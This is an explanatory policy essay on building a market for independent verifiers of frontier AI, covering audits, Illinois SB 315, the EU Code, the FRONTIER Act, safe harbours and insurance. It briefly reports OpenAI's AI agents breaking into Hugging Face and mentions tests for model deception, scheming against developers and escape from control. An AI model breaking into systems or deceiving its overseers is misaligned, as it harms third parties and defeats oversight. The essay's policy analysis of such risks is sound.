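# Creating a market for private verifiers of frontier AI

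## What private AI verifiers do and why few are hired

A private AI verifier is an organisation outside government, commercial or non-profit, that examines an AI developer's systems or safety practices and reports its own conclusions. The debate about verifiers is mostly about frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Verifiers are much smaller than these companies and tend to specialise. For example, Apollo Research looks for deception by models, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, estimates that there are a few dozen verifiers worldwide.

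Developers still do much of the safety testing themselves, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. Governments do some too, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release. The case for private verifiers rests on weaknesses in both arrangements. A developer testing its own product is under pressure to meet deadlines and win sales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that a single public examiner would hold a great deal of power over the technology. It proposes that private organisations do the examining, while the state sets minimum standards and punishes negligent work. Several recent laws and bills adopt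 a version of this split, and use the name "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a verifier that a public authority licenses or designates.

"AI verification" also refers to a separate technical field that works on ways to monitor computation in data centres, so that countries can check one another's compliance with agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers this field.

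### Four kinds of check

People use the word "verification" for at least four jobs. The most familiar is testing a model. Testers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to measure its abilities, such as hacking a network or helping with a biology experiment, or to find bad behaviour such as lying. These tests can catch problems before release, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings.

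A model test also doesn't cover the rest of the company. A developer with a well-behaved public chatbot may also have an unreleased model with wider permissions that no outsider has seen. It may secure its public service but protect its trained models so poorly that a thief could take one and run it without safeguards. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want verifiers to audit the developer's practices as a whole, including who decides on a release, how the company stores its models, what it does after an accident, and whether staff feel free to object. This is a much larger job than a test, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

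Checking a developer's claims is a narrower task, in which the verifier assesses whether the developer's statements about its models or safeguards are true. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did this when it reviewed the methods and evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to assess four statements about OpenAI's models, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that training did not reward models for working against their developers, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. These statements are specific enough that a verifier could find them false, but many claims are too vague for that, and confirming that a company "thought about safety" before a release shows almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want verifiers to judge developers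 against outside standards as well as their own words.

The fourth job is investigating after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit went in to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. There was so much material that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. An investigation like this can establish what happened in a single case, but an audit is needed to assess whether the company's other systems are safe.

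*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, asks for nearly all of this. It calls for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer and examine its systems, serious incidents, and training, deployment and oversight practices.

### What the parties want

A verifier may help a developer by finding a flaw before it causes an expensive accident, and a favorable report may win over a hesitant business customer or help in court. But a verifier could also delay a release, expose trade secrets or turn up bad news.

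Verifiers want income and reputation, but most of all they want access to models, because without it they can't evaluate unreleased ones. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. It says it takes no other compensation from them, so one of the best-known verifiers is not really hired.

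Business customers want one report they can trust instead of each having to examine a model themselves. Insurers want data on how often and how badly AI systems fail, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies because they lack such data. Governments want to know whether companies obey the rules without having to employ every specialist themselves. The public wants protection from accidents and misuse but has the least say in what a verifier examines.

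These interests overlap only in part. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects that current plans centre on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, while a company that uses AI to screen job applicants needs to know how the system behaves in that task, with its own staff and data. Brundage and colleagues reply that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had already audited the underlying model, and that making that model safer benefits every product built on it. Both points seem right, but the objection implies that business customers may not pay much for reports about catastrophic risk, because those reports don't cover how the system performs in their own use.

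### Why developers buy too little

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a hidden flaw will cause an accident costing $1 billion in all. A thorough outside check would cost the developer $4 million in fees, staff time and delay, and would halve the chance of the accident. The check would reduce expected harm by $10 million (1 per cent of $1 billion), leaving society $6 million better off. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear only a fifth of the damage, its expected saving is $2 million, less than the check costs, so it declines. A careful manager with a duty to shareholders might well do the same. The developer would buy the check if it bore more than 40 per cent of the damage, or if others contributed a little over $2 million. These figures are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever a developer bears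 only part of the damage.

Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this formally. Companies that deploy AI choose how much effort *v* to spend on verification, at a cost κ(*v*) that is convex, meaning that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. A company that keeps a fraction ϑ of the benefit chooses less effort than would be best for everyone whenever ϑ is below 1, and its effort falls to zero as ϑ does. The model covers companies' own checking rather than hired verifiers, but the same reasoning applies to both, since a fee to an outsider is also a private cost. Unlike the invented example, the model also includes the tools, precedents and knowledge that each company's checks produce and that its competitors can use for free.

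Competitors share in the damage too. When a Chinese producer sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, the distrust spread to the country's other milk producers and lasted at least a decade. But a shared interest in safety does not give any single company a reason to pay for checks while its competitors save the money. When industries do push for checks, they sometimes do it by supporting a law. Leaders of American aviation supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety rules.

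Outsiders also know too little to judge the checks, which makes the problem worse. Developers negotiate most evaluations under confidential contracts, and the reports they publish with new models often omit how the tests worked and sometimes even who did them. A careless developer can therefore make the same safety claims as a careful one, at lower cost. If, in the earlier example, any published report from an outside verifier brought in $3 million of extra business because customers could not tell a good report from a bad one, the thorough check would be worth buying. The developer would gain $2 million in avoided losses and $3 million in business, pay $4 million, and end up $1 million ahead. But if another verifier offered a superficial check for $1 million that would find nothing, the developer would choose it and end up $2 million ahead. More demand therefore does little for safety until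 somebody can judge the quality of the checks.

Even if customers and insurers pooled their money to hire a verifier, it would need the developer's consent to examine a frontier model's unreleased versions, training records and internal incident reports. Many other products can be tested without such consent. A consumer magazine, for example, can buy a car and crash it. Verifiers that AI developers invite also work on the developers' terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release but gave it four, although the standard that SecureBio follows says at least 20 are often necessary.

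Developers do sometimes invite verifiers in. Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will get model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data for their assessments. But OpenAI acted after a summer of accidents and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, tied the programme to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. It also kept control of the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that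 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, but access granted under political pressure is still a weak basis for a verifier's business, because the company can narrow it once the pressure eases.

### Weak demand and weak supply

Verifiers that want to grow also have trouble raising capital. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports observations from panellists at its February 2026 workshop on licensed verifiers in Paris. They said that industry demand for independent checks was not yet strong enough, largely because the services lacked visibility, and that venture capitalists hesitated to invest in a market that had not shown it could grow. Companies and investors each have a sensible reason to wait for the other, since few companies look for a service they have hardly seen and few investors will fund one that has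 hardly any buyers.

Fathom, which promotes this market, says it could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate deserves caution because demand is so low. Fathom's diagnosis is plausible but probably incomplete. Greater visibility might attract business customers who did not know such reports existed, but it would not persuade the developer in the example, who already knows what the check offers and finds that it costs more than it returns.

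Older industries have got past this point. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, now puts its safety mark on some 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues conclude from product testing that enough demand eventually produces qualified testers. They add that much of the demand came from regulation, and that legal mandates were often necessary to bring in every company. AI has few mandates so far. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits, complained in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts. Only one of the American laws that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted by October 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. It is an Illinois law, and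 the requirement begins in 2028. Brundage expects business customers and insurers to apply pressure sooner.

A working market would need four things. Developers need a reason to buy, such as a legal duty, a lower risk of being sued, or customers and insurers who insist on a report. Someone has to pay for the verification, though it need not be the developer being examined. Someone also has to supervise the verifiers, or buyers will keep choosing the $1 million check over the $4 million one. Finally, verifiers need enough skilled people and enough access to find what a developer has missed or would rather not disclose.

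## Laws and pledges that require a verifier

A legal duty gives a developer a reason to buy a check, but a small penalty may not change its decision. In the earlier example, declining the thorough check left the developer $2 million better off, so a guaranteed fine would have to exceed $2 million to change its decision. The law also has to specify a thorough check, or the developer will buy a superficial one to comply. How much useful demand a rule creates therefore depends on which developers it covers, how often they need a check, what the verifier must examine, and what happens to a developer that fails or refuses.

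### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out when Illinois passed its law in 2026.

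All three states make large developers publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In Illinois, the plan must cover how the company assesses and reduces those risks, protects its models from theft, uses outside evaluators and handles models that only its own staff use. The auditor then checks compliance. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended.

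Such an audit should catch a developer that promised to restrict access to a dangerous model and then let hundreds of employees use it. It is less useful against a weak framework, because a developer could write one that tolerates a lot of risk, follow it exactly and pass. Outsiders can at least read the published framework and object to it.

The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly gives private citizens no right to sue. A first fine of $1 million would not change the decision of the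 developer in the example. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, because openly defying a safety law looks bad to customers, but the fine gives them little reason to buy more than the minimum audit the law requires.

### The European Union

The European Union puts more weight on testing models. Companies can sign its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

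That exception is reasonable when verifiers are scarce, because a company may be unable to find one. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offered poor terms, and it would then be free to go ahead without an outside check.

Companies don't have to sign, and Meta refused to in 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but doesn't require them to hire an outsider to do it. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion and is much larger than the penalties in Illinois. A company that hires no evaluator isn't automatically fined, because it can still try to persuade the Commission that it has met the Act's requirements by other means.

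### The federal draft of June 2026

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. These companies would have had to hire a licensed IVO every six months and open their records, staff and systems to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Violations would have cost up to $1 million a day.

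The draft gave IVOs a broader job than the Illinois auditor has. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), IVOs would assess whether safeguards were adequate as well as whether the company complied with the law. If a system fell out of compliance or posed an imminent threat, the IVO would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in. The attorneys general could then ask a court for penalties or for an order against the developer. Fathom, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, favored this arrangement because it held developers to account without letting the government veto a model on its own. It is slower than a veto, because a prosecutor has to take up the case and persuade a judge before the developer can be made to stop.

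The audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. For the same three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, quickly questioned the limit on states. The proposal would have replaced the Illinois audit with a stricter federal one that might lapse.

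### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. The safety provisions went into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties. It differs from the June draft in whom it covers, what it requires of them and what the government can do in an emergency.

The bill sorts developers by size. A "large" frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and over the past three years has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual independent audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same three years. It would need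 both the annual audit and a licensed IVO to assess it continuously and report at least every six months. The IVO would also assess models that the developer uses only internally, which a rule about public releases would miss.

The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons, commit attacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. Mitigation is acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The IVO could therefore fault a plan even if the developer had followed it perfectly. But the test sets no upper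 limit on risk, so a developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could argue for accepting a much larger risk than a developer whose model only writes advertising.

A bad report would not stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to answer its report could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, by the third day the developer in the example would owe more in fines than it had saved by refusing. Rejecting the IVO's advice is not on the bill's list of punishable violations, although later regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

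Under the bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Unlike the June draft, the bill would let an official act before going to court. But it provides little between a written recommendation and an emergency order. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

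The IVO duty would also take a long time to start. The government would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the first licence followed six months after the rules, developers would not have to hire an IVO until the middle of 2029. This schedule avoids requiring companies to buy a service before anyone sells it, and a published date for future demand might persuade investors to fund new verifiers. But the duty would never begin if no good applicant came forward.

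The FRONTIER Act had not become law by 1 December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and it would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again, so the July text is a better guide to what its sponsors want than to what the law will be.

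### Promises by the companies

While Congress worked on these bills, developers also made pledges. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and committed the company to taking in embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies have since named outside organisations, as the previous section described, so the pledges have had some effect. But a pledge creates no licensing body, no attorney general can fine a company for falling short of its spirit, and the company largely decides whether it has kept it.

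On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

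The accord covers more companies than the two chief executives' pledges, and its signatories made their promise to a president who can embarrass them or favour their rivals. That may keep them hiring auditors for as long as he cares about the subject, but it does little to make the audits thorough. A company can keep its promise to have an external auditor by commissioning the superficial check from the example, and nobody has the legal power to reject that check.

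### Newsom's expert group

California may turn some of these promises into law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require frontier developers to embed a designated IVO on site, among other measures listed in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The four outside experts included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI. Their recommendations came out in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

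The report recommends mandatory checks throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's safety standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. Neither that account nor the longer list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a duty to embed verifiers on site. Continuous assessment with good access could come close to embedding, but a developer could also meet the requirement with remote access and regular interviews. The difference matters for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where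 investigators had to sort through a huge volume of internal records within days.

These recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. California has already passed laws to certify IVOs and register AI auditors, and the new proposals would add a duty to hire them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

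### How many checks the rules would create

Few companies train frontier models, so even strict rules would produce a small number of checks. Hendrix names five companies that the June draft would have covered: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The table is based on the assumptions that the same five fall under the Illinois law and count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, and that five smaller companies meet that Act's lower threshold. Each six-monthly IVO report counts as one check.

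| Rule | Status | Developers (assumed) | Checks per developer per year | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| June 2026 federal draft | Replaced by later bills | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| FRONTIER Act, other large developers | Bill | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The FRONTIER Act would create about 20 checks a year, counting three for each very large developer and one for each other large developer. If the number of developers in each group doubled, the total would rise to about 40. The Illinois audits might not add to the total, because the federal law could replace them. The total excludes extra assessments that officials could order after an accident.

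Rules that require tests of each model could create more work. If four developers sign the EU Code, each releases two new top models a year, and each model needs outside tests for four kinds of risk, they would need 32 evaluations a year. One verifier might do several at once, and the Code's exceptions would remove some. California's proposed checks at every stage of development could add more, but their number depends on standards the state has yet to write.

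Even if verifiers received the full $4 million per check that the thorough check cost in the example, 20 checks would bring in $80 million a year. A market of $100 billion a year, the low end of Fathom's estimate of "hundreds of billions", would need 25,000 checks at that price. The large estimates therefore depend on ordinary businesses buying verification for their own AI products, which none of these rules requires. A market of 20 checks would also give verifiers good reason to keep very large developers happy. Under the table's assumptions, a verifier that lost one such developer would lose access to a tenth of the federal market's clients and three of the 20 checks.

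### Which checks should be compulsory

Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. It prefers a voluntary system for other harms to people and property, in which companies seek verification to win customers, gain legal clarity or get insurance. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot of this kind.

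There is a good economic reason to require verification for catastrophic risks, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. The worse the disaster, the smaller the share of it the company will bear, so developers left to choose will buy too little verification against such risks. The case for keeping verification voluntary for all other harms is weaker, because some of them also fall on people who have no say in the purchase. A business that buys a faulty AI product can complain, sue or switch supplier, but a job applicant whom the product wrongly rejects may never learn that an AI system was involved, and the developer loses nothing.

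The main argument against requiring these checks is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy the law. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, he added that a legal requirement can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A developer may show an evaluator its worst results if it wants to learn about its model, but if it only wants to pass, it will withhold them when it can.

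A compulsory test could also give false comfort. Alex Mallen warned that model tests are a poor guide to behaviour in new settings, yet a government-backed pass might persuade a hospital or a bank to rely on a system that nobody really understands. Once companies and verifiers build their procedures around a weak test, they may resist a better one. More broadly, the Carnegie Endowment says in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late may leave society exposed to serious harm.

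Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, including Daniel King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, answer that it doesn't fix any test in law. Under the bill, IVOs choose their own methods, and the government must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete. This would let IVOs adopt better tests as they appear, but it doesn't help when no good test exists. An IVO would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no current evaluation can reliably quantify either. Two careful IVOs could examine the same developer and disagree, and officials would have trouble telling which was right.

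The state of the science is a stronger objection to some duties than to others. An auditor can establish whether a developer carried out the safety tests it promised, or protected its models as its plan required, without knowing how to measure the chance of a disaster. The Illinois law requires roughly this kind of audit. A rule that blocks a release because of a verifier's judgment needs much better evidence, since wrongly blocking a release could cost the company a great deal of money and wrongly allowing one could lead to deaths. Developers disagree about such rules. By Fathom's account, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a release when outside assessors find an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's proposal gives the government only an advisory role.

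Lawmakers could therefore require developers to admit verifiers and publish the verifiers' findings before requiring developers to follow every conclusion. Some tests would still be done only for show, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor registry, argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Waiting until the science matures is also a problem, because verifiers improve their tests by working with unreleased models and internal records, and without a legal duty they see only what developers choose to share.

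## Liability, insurance and customers as reasons to buy verification

A developer with no legal duty to hire a verifier may still hire one if a good report lowers its legal risk, cuts its insurance bill or wins it business. In the earlier example, the thorough check cost $4 million and saved the developer only $2 million, so these benefits would have to be worth at least another $2 million. To compare them, suppose that the $200 million an accident would cost the developer consists of $150 million in damages to victims and $50 million in lost business.

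### Ball's safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes a company's liability if the company has met a stated condition, such as passing verification. Ball proposed one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Fathom, where he was then a fellow, turned it into model legislation.

Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to sign up with one. A developer that did would have to meet the body's standards and pass an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it for injuries or property damage caused by other people's misuse of its models. The commission would periodically audit the private bodies and decide whether to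 renew their licences.

The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that stops complying. Civil rights and consumer protection laws still apply. The developer also remains liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escapes from an internal test and harms outsiders, so Ball's safe harbour probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

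Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball thinks a company that sells something as widely useful as intelligence can't be responsible for everything its customers do with it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and a phone company can't do the same with its lines. Ball also distrusts lawsuits as a way to make safety rules, because judges and juries with no expertise would write the rules case by case, and only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims.

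Suppose all the damages in the example come from misuse. Without a check, the developer's expected loss is $4 million (2 per cent of $200 million). With the thorough check and the safe harbour, its expected loss is $0.5 million (a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 million in business). The $3.5 million saving is less than the check costs. The developer would buy the check if it expected courts to award at least $175 million, compared with $350 million without the safe harbour. The safe harbour therefore makes the threat of a lawsuit about twice as effective at getting developers to buy checks, but it does little for a developer that doesn't expect to pay much anyway.

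The superficial check is a much better deal for the developer. It would cost $1 million and protect the developer from $150 million in possible damages, leaving it $2 million ahead on average, but the chance of an accident would stay at 2 per cent.

Ball's remedy is to penalise developers for choosing a lax verifier. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that harmed nobody. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lenient verifier, even if their competitors chose it for its leniency. But if there were only a few verifiers, revoking one licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate to do it.

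### The liability clause in SB 813

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, at first offered broader protection than Ball had proposed. Under the text of 26 March 2025, a company could defeat a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that its AI model or application held certification from a designated private body when the injury occurred. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

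This defence would also have protected businesses that used a certified product. The committee described a company that installs certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a weaker clause after the committee raised concerns. The 1 May 2025 version created a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. A court would have assumed that the developer was careful until the victim produced evidence that it wasn't. This protects a developer much less than immunity would, because anyone with a serious case would bring such evidence anyway.

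By 5 January 2026, McNerney had also dropped the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't list it among the bill's provisions, although a note on costs, copied from an earlier analysis, still mentions it. The analysis gives no reason for the change. The objections to the first draft explain why McNerney weakened the clause, but he may have had other reasons for dropping it. TechNet, a technology trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

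The June 2026 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), did not restore the protection. It said only that a company would not be liable solely because it had failed to meet one of the state's new standards. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September together with AB 1405, which creates the state's auditor registry. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, one of the two laws says an audit can help mitigate legal liability for harm from AI. This is a much smaller reward than the immunity in the first draft.

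Other states have kept some legal reward for verification. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* cites an Ohio bill that would give developers a presumption of reasonable care if they submit to a licensed IVO. In Connecticut's voluntary pilot, certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

### Does protection make developers careless?

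The main objection to a safe harbour is that a developer with a certificate has little reason to do more. Suppose the developer in the example has passed the thorough check and could now spend $750,000 on a safeguard that would cut the remaining chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If victims could still sue, the safeguard would save the developer $1 million, so the developer would buy it. With full protection from damages, it would save the developer only $250,000, so the developer would decline, even though the safeguard would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 million.

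The Judiciary Committee warned that the first draft of SB 813 would encourage this kind of box-ticking. It added that businesses using a certified product would have a reason not to look for dangers, because they might lose their defence if they knew about a problem.

Freedman made nearly the opposite argument in *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the proposal. He said that detailed government rules end up with a compliance department that ticks boxes and stays out of the way of the business, and that companies are more likely to strive for a standard if independent experts set it and keep raising it. He may be right that independent experts write better standards, but a better standard doesn't give a company that can't be sued any more financial reason to exceed it.

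The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that courts could reward good verification without a new rule. A developer can already tell a court that it met a demanding independent standard, and the court can decide whether that amounts to reasonable care. If the standard was poor, the victim can show that. This seems better than a safe harbour, because a developer that bought a superficial check would get little help from it in court.

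Anthropic also holds that complying with safety rules should not give developers legal immunity. The policy framework it published in June 2026 would require the developers it covers to hire independent evaluators, so they would not need a legal reward for doing so.

However, a reward that depends on a court's judgment is smaller. In the example, if a good report reduced the damages a developer expected to pay from $150 million to $100 million, the thorough check would save the developer $2.5 million. The developer would still need $1.5 million from elsewhere.

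### What an insurer could offer

An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays the damages when the developer loses in court, so it wants to know how likely an accident is. It could refuse to cover developers that no verifier has examined, or charge less to those with good reports.

In the example, the insurer would expect to pay $3 million in damages (2 per cent of $150 million). If it added 50 per cent for its own costs and profit, the premium would be $4.5 million. The thorough check would halve the chance of an accident and cut the premium to $2.25 million. The developer would save $2.25 million on insurance and $0.5 million in expected lost business, which is less than the $4 million the check would cost.

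The result changes if the insurer doesn't know how dangerous the model is. It might then assume a 4 per cent chance of an accident and charge $9 million. A check that convinced it the true figure was now 1 per cent would save the developer $6.75 million in premiums, far more than the check would cost. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers would charge more for uncertain risks, and that this surcharge would act as "a tax on opacity". Developers could lower it by making their systems easier to examine.

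Insurers would also have a good reason to reject the superficial check, because an insurer that gives a discount for a worthless report will eventually pay for the mistake in claims. A customer who trusts the same report may never find out it was worthless. Insurers are therefore a more promising source of demand for thorough verification than the general public, which can't tell good reports from bad.

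But the developer has to want insurance. A company that could afford to pay $150 million in damages might prefer to take that risk rather than spend $9 million on a premium. Voluntary insurance therefore puts more pressure on smaller companies, which a single lawsuit could ruin, than on the largest developers.

An insurer may also have reasons to pay for safety that its customers lack. A researcher writing for the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, so its owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gets much more. Similarly, an insurer that covered hundreds of businesses using the same AI model could gain from an audit of that model that no single business would buy.

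### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

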